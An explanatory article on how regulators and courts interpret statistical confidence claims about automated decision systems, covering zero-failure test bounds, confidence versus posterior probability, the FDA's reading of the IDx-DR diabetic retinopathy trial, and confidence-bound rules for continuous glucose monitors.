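# How Regulators and Courts Read Statistical Confidence Claims About Automated Decision Systems

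## What a 95 percent claim says, and what certifiers must decide

Automated decision systems are computer programs that make or recommend decisions that affect people, such as which patients need a specialist, which defendants are likely to reoffend, or when a car should brake. Before a system goes on sale, or a court relies on its output, someone has to judge whether it works well enough. The evidence comes mostly from tests, and developers report the results as statistical claims such as "safe with 95 percent probability". The regulator, judge or auditor who receives the claim has to answer yes or no. Medical device regulators, vehicle safety authorities, courts that sentence offenders or hear DNA evidence, and cities that make employers audit their hiring software all face this problem.

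Much depends on what the 95 percent measures, and the phrase leaves that open. Take an invented system that reads chest X-rays and decides which patients can go home without seeing a doctor. A failure is a wrong decision. If the developer calls the system safe with 95 percent probability, the claim could have any of four meanings:

- A confidence statement about a rate. The developer used a test that lets a bad system through at most 5 times in 100, and the system passed.
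- A posterior probability. Given the test results and some starting belief, there is a 95 percent chance that the system's failure rate is acceptably low.
- A success rate across uses. The system decides correctly for 95 of every 100 patients.
- A forecast for one person. This patient, with this X-ray, has a 95 percent chance of a correct decision.

These can take quite different values for the same system on the same data.

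### Fifty-nine tests without a failure

Suppose the developer picks 59 X-rays at random from the kind of patients the system will see, and the system gets every one right. The point estimate of its failure rate, the single best figure with no allowance for sampling error, is then zero, but it should not be taken literally. *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* (Kaye and Stern, 2025), a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence written for US judges, discusses firearms examiners who compared 45 pairs of cartridge cases from different guns and made no false match. It would be extraordinary if those examiners never erred in repeated experiments, so an interval of zero width around zero can't be right.

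A better approach is to work out how bad the system could be and still pass. If it fails at a rate $p$, and the cases are independent of each other, the probability of 59 correct decisions in a row is $(1-p)^{59}$. At a failure rate of 5 percent this comes to

$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.049,$$

and for any worse system it is smaller still. So a system that fails 5 percent of the time or more would get through this test less than 5 times in 100. On that basis the developer may claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below 5 percent.

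Statisticians describe the same reasoning as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is the default assumption that the tester tries to discredit, here that the failure rate is 5 percent or more. A type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, which here means certifying a system that fails too often. The rule "certify after 59 clean tests" keeps the chance of that error under 5 percent. But a system with a true failure rate of 1 percent, well inside the limit, has only a $0.99^{59} \approx 0.55$ chance of passing, so its developer would be refused certification nearly half the time (a type II error).

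One can also express the result as an interval. A 95 percent confidence interval for an unknown quantity $\theta$ consists of two limits, $L$ and $U$, which a fixed recipe computes from the data $X$ in such a way that

$$P_\theta\big(L(X) \le \theta \le U(X)\big) \ge 0.95$$

whatever the true value of $\theta$ happens to be. A one-sided confidence bound keeps only one of the limits. For the X-ray system the upper bound is the value of $U$ that solves $(1-U)^{59} = 0.05$, or 4.95 percent.

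In this definition $\theta$ stays fixed and the limits vary from study to study. The 95 percent is a property of the procedure that produces the limits, not of the limits from any one study. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, illustrate this with a deliberately silly procedure for estimating an average from two measurements. If the first measurement is larger than the second, the procedure reports an interval from minus infinity to plus infinity; otherwise it reports an empty interval. The interval contains the average half the time, so this is a valid 50 percent confidence procedure. Yet anyone who looks at the interval knows for certain whether it contains the average.

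Jerzy Neyman, who founded the theory of confidence intervals in the 1930s, asked whether one can say, once the sample is in, that the true value lies between the computed limits with the stated probability. "The answer is obviously in the negative," he wrote, in a passage that Morey and colleagues quote. He meant the intervals as a rule of conduct, under which the user decides "to behave as if we actually knew" that the value is inside and accepts a known rate of error over the long run. That is fairly close to what a regulator does when setting a pass mark for a whole class of products, but far from what a judge does when deciding one disputed fact.

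Courts often miss the distinction. Kaye and Stern cite a federal court in California (2018) and the Nebraska Supreme Court (2017), both of which took a 95 percent interval to mean that the true value was 95 percent likely to lie inside it. In 1992, a federal appeals court misread the interval differently, as the range in which 95 percent of repeat studies would land; in simulations, the average is about 83 percent. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies of how people interpret these quantities, found the first misreading widespread even among people with advanced statistical training. *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers* says that statistics professors around the world try, and largely fail, to teach students not to read intervals this way.

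A cruder mistake is to quote the confidence level without the limit on the failure rate. Five tests with no failures support a claim of 95 percent confidence, but only that the failure rate is below 46 percent. Kaye and Stern call statements of confidence with no interval "practically meaningless".

### From confidence to probability

Most people who hear "95 percent" want to know how likely it is that the system meets the limit. That is a posterior probability: the probability of a claim after one combines the data with a stated starting belief, the prior. Bayes' rule does the combining. For a hypothesis $H$ and data $D$,

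$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D \mid H)\,P(H) + P(D \mid \text{not } H)\,P(\text{not } H)}.$$

Start with a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally plausible. After 59 clean tests the posterior probability that the rate is below 5 percent works out at

$$\int_0^{0.05} 60\,(1-p)^{59}\,dp = 1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95.$$

With a uniform prior, the confidence level and the posterior probability nearly coincide, so the common mistake of reading one as the other does no harm. But a uniform prior is a strange assumption for a medical product, because it implies a 50 percent chance, before any testing, that the system gets most patients wrong.

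Now suppose a regulator has seen many products of this type. In the regulator's experience 95 percent of them fail at a rate of 6 percent, just over the limit, and 5 percent fail at a rate of 1 percent. A system of the worse type produces 59 clean tests with probability $0.94^{59} \approx 0.026$, and one of the better type with probability $0.99^{59} \approx 0.553$. The posterior probability that this system is one of the better ones is

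$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.553}{0.05 \times 0.553 + 0.95 \times 0.026} \approx 0.53.$$

The tests and the confidence statement are the same as before, but the probability that the system meets the limit has dropped from 95 percent to 53 percent. A clean run is strong evidence, since it is about 21 times as probable from a good system as from a bad one, a figure statisticians call the likelihood ratio. But the starting odds were 19 to 1 against the system being good, so the clean run made the odds only slightly better than even.

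The main objection to posterior probabilities in legal settings is that they require a prior, and the tests can't settle which prior the regulator should use. Kaye and Stern grant that posterior probabilities bear directly on the hypotheses that interest a court, but add that they are necessarily subjective. US courts have rarely seen them outside parentage testing and software that interprets DNA mixtures. A confidence statement avoids any argument about priors, but it doesn't give the probability that the claim is true.

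### Many uses, and one patient

The success rate across uses is another separate quantity. For the regulator with the pessimistic prior, the chance that the system decides correctly for the next patient is $0.53 \times 0.99 + 0.47 \times 0.94$, or about 97 percent. This regulator can therefore expect the system to be right about 97 times in 100 while giving it only a 53 percent chance of meeting its limit. Mistaking a 95 percent success rate for 95 percent confidence that the system meets its limit is more dangerous than the reverse mistake, because a system with that success rate makes a wrong decision for 50 patients in every thousand.

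An overall rate can also hide large differences between people. If the system fails for 30 percent of patients who have had lung surgery and 1 percent of the rest, and one patient in ten has had the surgery, the overall failure rate is 3.9 percent. That is within the limit, but it greatly understates the risk for patients who have had lung surgery.

Each patient belongs to many groups at once, and each group has its own rate, so there is no obvious right group to use. In *On Individual Risk* (2014), the statistician Philip Dawid surveyed various meanings of "individual risk" and found all of them unsatisfactory to some degree. He suggests that someone forecasting whether a man called Cain will commit a violent act should consider everything known about Cain, and about others both like and unlike him, and then name the odds at which the forecaster would bet. The forecast will come close to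 a group's rate only under strong conditions, such as treating Cain as interchangeable with the group's other members. Otherwise the rate informs the forecast but doesn't determine it. One can check many such forecasts together by seeing whether events given a 30 percent chance happen about 30 percent of the time. Dawid rejects scoring them as estimates of some objective risk inside each person.

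### The zero-failure formula

Nothing in the calculation depends on 59 tests or on 95 percent. For $n$ clean tests and confidence $1-\alpha$, the upper bound $U$ on the failure rate solves $(1-U)^n = \alpha$, so that

$$U = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}.$$

Turned round, the number of clean tests that a limit $p$ requires is $n \ge \ln\alpha / \ln(1-p)$. At 95 percent confidence $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly $-3$, and for small $U$ the logarithm $\ln(1-U)$ is close to $-U$. The equation $n\ln(1-U) = \ln 0.05$ then shrinks to

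$$U \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

the "rule of three". For 59 tests it gives 5.1 percent, against an exact value of 4.95.

Drug-safety staff use this rule to estimate an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no trial participant suffered, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes it as part of regulatory practice. The exact formula lets the user choose another confidence level, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends for small early trials. AI researchers use the same arithmetic. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies it to control programs trained by trial and error. Kaur (2026), from the research arm of the security company APIsec, applies it in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* to tests that try to provoke harmful output from AI models.

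| Clean tests | Confidence | Upper bound on failure rate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 90% | 5.0% | Control programs in *CORE-RL* |
| 45 | 95% | 6.4% | Firearms examiners in Kaye and Stern, who round up to 6.5% |
| 59 | 95% | 5.0% | The X-ray system |
| 299 | 95% | 1.0% | Harmful-output tests in Kaur |
| 520 | 95% | 0.57% | A clean run on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts |

The number 59 also appears in nuclear engineering, where analysts run a computer model of an accident 59 times and take the highest result as a limit. In this "95/95" criterion, one 95 is the percentage of outcomes that the limit should cover, and the other is the percentage confidence that it does. *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) finds that the limit tends to overshoot its target substantially, so using so few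 runs makes it overly cautious. Stating both percentages is good practice, because a claim such as "safe with 95 percent probability" gives only one.

If the test allowed one failure, the developer would need 93 cases instead of 59 to support the same claim about the X-ray system. Rare harms require far more testing. By the rule of three, supporting a limit of one failure in a billion hours, a figure familiar from aviation, would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure. Kaur makes a related point with likelihood ratios. If the question is whether a model produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000, a run of 520 prompts with no harmful output is 0.77 times as probable under the higher rate as under the lower, so it is only weak evidence for the lower rate.

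### What an interval leaves out

These calculations account only for sampling error, the chance differences between a sample and the population it came from. They do not account for bias such as mothers' selective memory of the drugs they used in pregnancy, although a federal appeals court said in 1989 that a confidence interval did. Kaye and Stern explain that interviewing every mother in the country would remove the sampling error but not the bias. Four other sources of error are especially important for automated systems.

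Unrepresentative test data is the most familiar problem. Kaye and Stern describe a machine-learning study on autism diagnosis that left out borderline cases; accuracy fell when those cases were added back. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many research teams trained systems on chest scans in which the disease-free examples came from children, and the systems learned to tell children from adults. Fifty-nine X-rays from one hospital's machine may share a similar quirk. They may also be so alike that they amount to far fewer than 59 independent tests.

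The reference labels may be wrong too. Someone has to decide the correct answer for each X-ray, and if that person misses the same faint shadows as the system, failures count as successes. If the graders catch only half of all failures, 59 clean tests would support a limit of about 10 percent, not 5. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises medical reviewers to find out, when a trial reports no harm, how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

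A system may also perform differently after the test. A software update can in effect create a new system, and a new scanner or a different mix of patients can make an unchanged system perform worse. Kaye and Stern say that confidence in a predictor's accuracy requires continuing checks even after a successful outside validation. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a statistical certificate for AI systems and would require a new one after every material update or change in the conditions of use.

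Selective reporting can mislead even when every test is sound. A system that fails 5 percent of the time has a 4.9 percent chance of getting through a series of 59 tests without a failure. If the developer runs twenty series and publishes the best, the chance that at least one has no failures is about 63 percent. Milder forms are easy to overlook. Suppose a tester sees one failure in the first 59 cases, adds 34 more, finds no further failures and reports one failure in 93. Either result, none in 59 or one in 93, looks valid on its own, but allowing both routes to a pass raises the chance of certifying this system from 4.9 to about 7.5 percent. *CORE-RL* recommends enlarging a test only while early results look promising, which saves effort, but the bound must then account for the extra looks at the data.

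### What the decision-maker has to settle

Regulators, courts and the public use these figures in different ways. In market authorisation, a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration decides whether a company may sell a product. In conformity assessment, a European Union procedure, a manufacturer shows before sale that its product meets legal requirements, sometimes with an independent body checking the work. A judge ruling on admissibility decides whether a jury may hear an expert's figures at all, although according to Kaye and Stern, disputes over statistics are often about how much weight the figures deserve. A ruling about one person, such as a prison sentence, applies what is known about groups to someone who may not resemble them. A published audit may not lead to any official decision, and readers draw their own conclusions.

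In most of these settings the legal question is either whether a risk is acceptable or whether someone has proved a fact. A confidence level can't answer the first question because it doesn't set the limit on acceptable risk. A 5 percent failure rate might be acceptable in a program that sorts holiday photographs, but few people would accept it in one that sends patients home. Levy and Perl, who are promoting their own verification method, observe that none of the major AI frameworks, including EU law, states an acceptable risk as a number. They compare the choice to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will tolerate to get around. The 95 percent confidence level is also a choice, made by convention. A regulator who cared more about keeping bad systems out than about letting good ones in could ask for 99 percent confidence, which would take 90 tests without a failure.

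Proving a fact in court raises a different difficulty, because a statistical result can be mistaken for the probability that the fact is true. In a 2007 drug case in Illinois, a plaintiff had a study with a p-value of 0.15, meaning that chance alone would produce data at least that extreme 15 percent of the time. She argued that this represented "85% certainty" and therefore met the usual civil standard, under which a fact must be more likely true than not. Kaye and Stern list this argument among the misreadings, since a p-value is not the probability that chance explains the result. In the X-ray example, a civil court that shared the regulator's prior would put the probability that the failure rate was below 5 percent at 53 percent, and so would find that fact proved. One or two more bad products in the regulator's past experience could have reversed the finding, even with the same 59 tests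 and 95 percent confidence.

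## The first autonomous diagnostic AI: how the FDA read the IDx-DR trial

Diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes causes to the blood vessels at the back of the eye, is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have the eye exams that doctors recommend. IDx-DR, made by the Iowa company IDx (now Digital Diagnostics), checks photographs of the retina for the disease. Staff at an ordinary clinic take two pictures of each eye, and the software reports whether it detected more than mild retinopathy, or that the pictures are too poor to judge. No doctor needs to look at the pictures. In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine to be authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

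Most new devices reach the US market by comparison with an older one. IDx had no suitable older device for comparison, so it used the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. When the FDA grants a De Novo request, the product can go on sale, and the agency creates a device category with rules for later products of the same kind.

The law requires "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective. Under FDA regulations, a device is safe if its probable benefits to health outweigh its probable risks, and effective if it will give clinically significant results in a significant portion of the people it is meant for. Both findings must rest on valid scientific evidence. Neither definition includes a numerical threshold, so the threshold has to come from the trial plan. Statisticians call it a performance goal. It is fixed before the study, and the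 device must be shown to beat it.

### The trial

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a study that IDx paid for and that Abràmoff, a shareholder and director of the company, helped design. Between January and July 2017, ten primary care sites enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The camera operators had never photographed an eye professionally and received four hours of training.

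After the AI had given its result, a certified photographer took three-dimensional reference pictures of each patient's retinas, covering more than twice the area of the AI's own images, and scanned the retinas' thickness. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote, without knowing what the AI had found. An outside firm kept the algorithm locked and held the results, so IDx could not adjust its software during the trial. The FDA had input on the endpoints, statistical tests and design, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Multi-center Study to Evaluate Performance of an Automated Device*, a copy of the trial's public registration. This design is much stronger than the usual test on stored images, and it largely rules out selective reporting.

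Of the 892 people who completed the procedures, 40 had no grading from the reading centre and 33 had no usable AI result, which left 819. The reading centre found more than mild retinopathy in 198 of them. The AI flagged 173 of those 198, so its sensitivity (the share of people with a condition whom a test flags) was 87.4 percent. It cleared 556 of the other 621, so its specificity (the share of people without the condition whom a test clears) was 89.5 percent.

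The headline figures, 87.2 percent for sensitivity and 90.7 percent for specificity, differ slightly from the raw proportions. Partway through, the trial began to recruit people with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough cases, and the 90.7 percent corrects for this "enrichment". The 87.2 percent comes instead from a standard small-sample adjustment, which here amounts to adding half a hit and half a miss to 173 hits in 198 cases, giving 173.5/199. In its decision summary, the FDA describes the 87.2 percent as corrected for enrichment, but Abràmoff and colleagues write that they planned no such correction for sensitivity. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a page in a consultancy's device database, carries the summary's full text.

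### 75 percent or 85 percent?

Abràmoff and colleagues report a sensitivity of 87.2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 81.8 to 91.2, and compare it with a "superiority endpoint" of 85 percent. They write that the system exceeded all such endpoints, and Digital Diagnostics' *Pivotal Trial Results Behind the FDA's First Ever Clearance* repeats the claim. The trial did not show that sensitivity was above 85 percent, because the interval extends more than three points below that value, but most readers would conclude from the claim that it had.

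The methods section gives a different pass mark. The trial had to reject the null hypothesis that sensitivity was below 75 percent. The alternative hypothesis, 85 percent, was a guess at the device's true performance, which statisticians use to work out how many patients they need. If the true sensitivity were 85 percent, a trial with 149 diseased patients would have about an 85 percent chance of showing that it was above 75 percent.

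Anyone can check the result against both values. For an observed share $\hat p$ among $n$ patients and a comparison value $p_0$, the usual test statistic is

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}.$$

With $\hat p = 173/198$, this gives 4.0 against 75 percent and 0.94 against 85 percent. The first is far above the 1.96 that a one-sided test at the 2.5 percent level requires. The second corresponds to a p-value of about 0.175, or 0.20 with an exact binomial calculation, so a device with a sensitivity of exactly 85 percent would do at least this well in about one trial in five.

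| Measure | Observed | Compared with | One-sided p-value | Rejected at 2.5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 173 of 198 | 75% (null) | below 0.0001 | Yes |
| Sensitivity | 173 of 198 | 85% (planning value) | about 0.2 | No |
| Specificity | 556 of 621 | 77.5% (null) | below 0.0001 | Yes |
| Specificity | 556 of 621 | 82.5% (planning value) | below 0.0001 | Yes |

The distinction makes no difference for specificity, because the device easily beat both values, but it matters a good deal for sensitivity, which Abràmoff and colleagues call the patient safety criterion. With 198 diseased patients, the device needed 161 correct results (81.3 percent) to reject 75 percent and 179 to reject 85 percent, and it got 173. If its true sensitivity is around 87.4 percent, a trial with a good chance of showing that it exceeds 85 percent would need roughly 1,900 people with the disease, almost ten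 times as many as this one had.

On a more charitable reading, the FDA may have wanted both a confidence bound above 75 percent and a point estimate above 85 percent. Abràmoff and colleagues write that the planning values reflected "pre-specified regulatory requirements" and that they had discussed the endpoints with the agency. Requiring both would be a sensible design, and the device would have met it. But the published success rule requires only that the trial reject both null hypotheses. A minimum point estimate is also a fairly weak requirement, since a device with a true sensitivity of 83 percent would still reach 85 percent in about one trial in five.

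In its decision summary, the FDA calls 85 and 82.5 percent "performance thresholds" and never mentions 75 or 77.5. It concludes that the device met "predetermined sensitivity and specificity standards". Someone who read only this document would naturally think the trial had ruled out a sensitivity of 85 percent. The FDA gives a slightly different interval for the observed sensitivity, 81.9 to 92.9 percent, but it also starts below 85.

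The trial showed very clearly that sensitivity was above 75 percent, so none of this makes the authorisation a mistake. Whether 75 percent is good enough is a medical judgement, and neither document explains why that threshold was chosen. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly caught 33, 34 or 73 percent of cases, measured against the same grading scale. A more recent study of AI eye screening in Danish clinics, *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, found no universally accepted threshold for sensitivity or specificity.

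MedTech Dive mistakenly reversed the two figures in its news coverage, reporting a sensitivity of 90.7 percent and a specificity of 87.2 percent. The reversed figures would mean that the AI missed about 9 of every 100 patients with the disease, when it actually missed about 13.

### A posterior probability beside an error rate

Abràmoff and colleagues state the success rule in two ways. One is a type I error rate of 2.5 percent for each hypothesis. The other is a posterior probability:

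$$P_\pi(H_A \mid \text{Data}) > 0.975,$$

where $H_A$ is the hypothesis that sensitivity is at least 75 percent or, for the second test, that specificity is at least 77.5 percent. The posterior probability depends on a prior, which the article does not specify.

Under a uniform prior, 173 detected cases and 25 missed cases give a posterior probability above 99.99 percent that sensitivity exceeds 75 percent. The probability that it exceeds 85 percent is only about 80 percent, well short of the required 97.5 percent. The choice between 75 and 85 percent therefore matters just as much in the Bayesian analysis. As with the X-ray system, the two versions of the rule give nearly the same result under a uniform prior, which may be why the investigators saw no conflict in writing down both.

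The FDA had accepted posterior probabilities in device trials for years. Its *Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Statistics in Medical Device Clinical Trials* (2010) describes a common decision rule in which a developer has demonstrated a claim "with reasonable assurance" if the claim's posterior probability is large enough, which ties the statutory phrase to a probability. The required probability depends on the stakes. For a device that might cause death or serious disability, the agency suggests it could want to be 90, 95 or even 99 percent certain that the risk is small. ODT's *FDA Seeks to Streamline Clinical Trials* (2010) reported that when the FDA issued the guidance, it had already approved several devices whose applications included Bayesian studies.

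The guidance is not binding, but it says developers should agree the prior with the FDA before the trial starts and should not switch between Bayesian and conventional analysis afterwards. The probability of the claim before any new data should be lower than the probability that counts as success, since otherwise a favourable prior could hide a poor result. The FDA still asks for the type I error rate. If it finds that rate too high, one remedy is to raise the required posterior probability to 97, 98 or 99 percent. A developer who follows this advice will have a rule much like the one for IDx-DR, with both a posterior probability and an error rate.

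A favourable prior could have let the device pass the 85 percent test that it failed above. An almost identical version of the AI had scored 97 percent sensitivity on a laboratory set of images. If IDx had counted that result as prior evidence worth 60 patients, 58 of them correctly flagged, the posterior probability that sensitivity exceeds 85 percent would have risen from 80 to about 98 percent, enough to pass. The FDA's conditions for using a prior should prevent this. Under the 2010 guidance, clinicians should have no reason to expect the new trial to come out systematically better or worse than the earlier studies used for the prior. Abràmoff and colleagues expected a lower result in the clinic than in the laboratory, for good reasons such as less experienced photographers and a more demanding reference standard.

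The FDA's draft *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) has since drawn the distinction more sharply, though only for drugs and biological products. A sponsor may choose the posterior threshold to keep the type I error rate at a set level, typically 2.5 percent. Or, if the prior accurately summarises what was known before the trial, the agency may read the posterior probability directly, so that a 98 percent probability that a product is effective leaves a 2 percent probability that it is ineffective. The IDx-DR rule looks like the first approach, so its 0.975 is a pass mark and should not be quoted as a 97.5 percent chance that the device is good enough.

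### The people missing from the analysis

The interval for sensitivity is based only on the 819 people with complete results. Abràmoff and colleagues also calculated a worst case, in which the reading centre would have contradicted the AI on all 40 people without a grading. Sensitivity then falls to 80.7 percent (95 percent interval 76.7 to 84.2) and specificity to 89.8 percent. They write that these results would still reject the null hypotheses. For sensitivity, this makes sense only if the threshold was 75 percent rather than 85, because the whole interval lies below 85.

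The interval also looks too narrow. An interval that narrow would require more than 400 people with the disease, and the trial had at most 238, even if all 40 missing patients had it. The formula that exactly reproduces the main interval gives about 75 to 85 percent here, so the lower limit in this worst case is almost at the pass mark. But the scenario is very pessimistic, because it assumes the AI was wrong about all 40 missing patients, when it was wrong about 11 percent of the others.

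The FDA's decision summary reports the same worst-case percentages as the article but describes them differently. In that description, the FDA counts 35 missing gradings and 38 patients with poor images, although elsewhere in the summary it uses the article's figures of 40 and 33. It also assumes that all 35 people with missing gradings had the disease. That assumption could not lower the specificity, which depends only on people without the disease, so the article's description fits better. These discrepancies would not have changed the decision.

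Ten of the 33 people whose images the AI could not judge had more than mild retinopathy. If they counted as misses, sensitivity would be 173 out of 208, or 83 percent. According to the product's warnings, clinics should retest such patients or refer them to a specialist, so leaving them out of the calculation is reasonable as long as clinics do so.

The people left out of the analysis also differed from those included. Almost half had cataracts or lenses that the graders could not assess, compared with a tenth of those analysed. Some 47 percent were Black, compared with 28 percent of those analysed. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, but a simple test of those two shares gives a p-value of about 0.001. This is only one comparison, chosen after the fact, but it is a reason to check whether the AI fails to produce a result more often for some groups.

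### How the FDA weighed the misses

Beyond checking the threshold, the FDA found that the device's "high accuracy" made the potential risk of false negatives low, and that its probable benefits therefore outweighed its probable risks. The device missed one diseased patient in eight, which is not obviously a low risk, but the agency had other reasons for its decision. The AI caught 37 of the 38 people with sight-threatening disease, including all 16 with the most advanced form, so most of the misses were milder cases. A false alarm leads only to an eye exam that the patient should be having every year anyway, and many of these patients would otherwise have had no exam.

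The FDA also relied on repeat screening, because retinopathy usually progresses slowly and a later test may catch what an earlier one missed. However, in a separate study, operators imaged 24 people ten times each, and the AI gave the same result every time for 23 of them. Such consistency is desirable, but it suggests that a prompt retest would often repeat the same miss. A later test helps mainly because the disease has had time to become more visible.

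### How likely is one result to be right?

A patient who has just had a positive result will want to know how likely it is to be correct. This is the positive predictive value, and it depends on how common the disease is. With prevalence $\pi$, sensitivity $Se$ and specificity $Sp$, Bayes' rule gives

$$PPV = \frac{Se\,\pi}{Se\,\pi + (1-Sp)(1-\pi)}.$$

The negative predictive value is the probability that a negative result is correct. In the trial, 173 of the 238 positive results (73 percent) and 556 of the 581 negative results (96 percent) were correct. The FDA and Abràmoff et al. both put the prevalence at 23.8 percent, although 198 of the 819 participants had the disease, which is 24.2 percent.

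The trial's prevalence depended partly on how it recruited patients. Among the 319 analysed patients who joined through the enrichment scheme, 32 percent had the disease, compared with 19 percent of the other 500. A clinic that screens everyone with diabetes every year might find a much lower prevalence, because it will already have found and referred most of the existing cases. The table applies the observed sensitivity and specificity to three prevalences, the last of which is hypothetical.

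| Prevalence | Positive result correct | Negative result correct | All results correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.2% (whole trial) | 73% | 96% | 89% |
| 19.4% (without enrichment) | 67% | 97% | 89% |
| 5% (a low-risk clinic) | 31% | 99% | 89% |

At 5 percent prevalence, a thousand patients would include 50 with the disease, and the AI would flag 44 of them. It would also flag 99 of the 950 patients without the disease. More than two out of three positive results would be wrong, even though the software was the same and the overall share of correct results had hardly changed. So the device has no single "probability of being right". *IDx-DR for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, a review for family doctors, rightly states that its predictive values apply at a prevalence of 24 percent. The FDA lists the predictive values of 73 and 96 percent among the key results, next to sensitivity and specificity,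 without stating the prevalence.

Even sensitivity depends partly on what the graders count as disease. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reviews a Dutch study in which IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 91 percent under one set of grading criteria and 68 percent, too low to pass a 75 percent test, under another.

### The rules for later products

With the De Novo grant, the FDA created a category called "retinal diagnostic software device". FDA's *Medical Devices; Ophthalmic Devices; Classification of the Retinal Diagnostic Software Device* (2022) placed the category in class II, whose devices must meet "special controls" in addition to the rules for all devices. eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices* lists these controls in section 886.1100 of the federal device regulations. Developers must test sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values under the expected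 conditions of use, and provide a confidence interval for each. The label must summarise the device's performance, also with confidence intervals. If a developer takes several samples from one patient, such as one from each eye, the analysis must not treat them as independent without good reason. The IDx-DR trial avoided this problem by giving each patient a single grade, based on the worse eye.

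The regulation sets no minimum for any of these measures, no confidence level for the intervals and no prevalence for the predictive values. Some glucose monitors, by contrast, must meet a confidence bound written into their regulation. Later makers of eye-screening software must report their uncertainty, but the FDA decides case by case how much is acceptable, often by comparing the software with a product already on sale. The FDA cleared IDx-DR version 2.3 on that basis in 2022, using images from the 2017 trial. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* gives the version's sensitivity as 87.7 percent, with an interval from 82.2 to 92.0, which again starts below 85.

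## Glucose monitors: a confidence bound written into regulation

A continuous glucose monitor is a small sensor that people with diabetes wear for days or weeks. A fine probe measures glucose in the fluid just under the skin, and software turns the signal into an estimate of blood glucose, usually every five minutes. An integrated monitor can also send its readings to other devices, including automated insulin pumps. The pump's software uses the readings to set the insulin dose, normally without anyone checking them first.

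Insulin lowers blood glucose, so a reading that is too high can make the pump give too much insulin and cause a severe low, which can lead to seizures or unconsciousness. A reading that is too low can make the pump withhold insulin the person needs. The usual target range is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). *Trends in accuracy management of continuous glucose monitoring systems* (Torimoto and Okada, 2026) reports that an error of only 15 to 20 mg/dL can lead an automated system to overdose insulin or fail to detect low blood glucose.

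The FDA created a category for integrated monitors in March 2018, when it authorised the Dexcom G6 through the De Novo route that IDx-DR also used. The category's rules, in section 862.1355 of title 21 of the federal regulations, include numerical pass marks. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) gives the full text.

### The adult requirements

The company must compare the monitor's readings with laboratory measurements of blood drawn at the same time. Seven requirements concern the share of readings that come close enough to the laboratory value. For each one, the lower one-sided 95 percent confidence bound on that share must exceed a threshold.

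| When the monitor reads | A reading counts if it is within | Lower bound must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | 15 mg/dL | 85% |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | 15% | 70% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | 15% | 80% |
| Below 70 mg/dL | 40 mg/dL | 98% |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | 40% | 99% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | 40% | 99% |
| Any value | 20% | 87% |

Four more requirements limit dangerous errors without using a confidence bound. The monitor may never read below 70 mg/dL when blood glucose is above 180, or above 180 when it is below 70. No more than 1 percent of readings may show glucose rising by more than 1 mg/dL a minute when it is falling by more than 2. The same limit applies to readings that show it falling by more than 1 when it is rising by more than 2.

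Unlike the IDx-DR documents, the regulation clearly states both the threshold and the statistic that must exceed it. Even so, summaries can easily leave out the confidence bound. Torimoto and Okada summarise the first requirement as at least 85 percent of values within 15 mg/dL, which applies the threshold to the point estimate and is much easier to meet.

### How much harder the bound is to meet

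Suppose a study collects 200 readings below 70 mg/dL, and treat them for now as independent. Under a rule that the point estimate must exceed 85 percent, 171 accurate readings would be enough. Under the actual rule, the exact calculation for $k$ accurate readings out of $n$ requires

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\,0.85^{\,i}\,0.15^{\,n-i} < 0.05.$$

For 200 readings, the smallest $k$ that works is 179, or 89.5 percent. A monitor with a true share of 85 percent would get at least 179 right about 4 percent of the time, and at least 178 right 6 to 7 percent of the time.

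| Readings | Needed if the estimate must exceed 85% | Needed if the bound must exceed 85% | Chance that a monitor with a true share of 88% meets the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43 (86%) | 47 (94%) | 13% |
| 200 | 171 (85.5%) | 179 (89.5%) | 30% |
| 2,000 | 1,701 (85.1%) | 1,727 (86.4%) | 99% |

The last column shows that under the bound rule, a monitor that is truly good enough will usually fail on 50 readings and almost always pass on 2,000. The point-estimate rule has the opposite weakness. In studies with 50 readings, a monitor with a true share of 82 percent, which ought to fail, would pass about 30 percent of the time under that rule, compared with between 1 and 2 percent under the bound rule.

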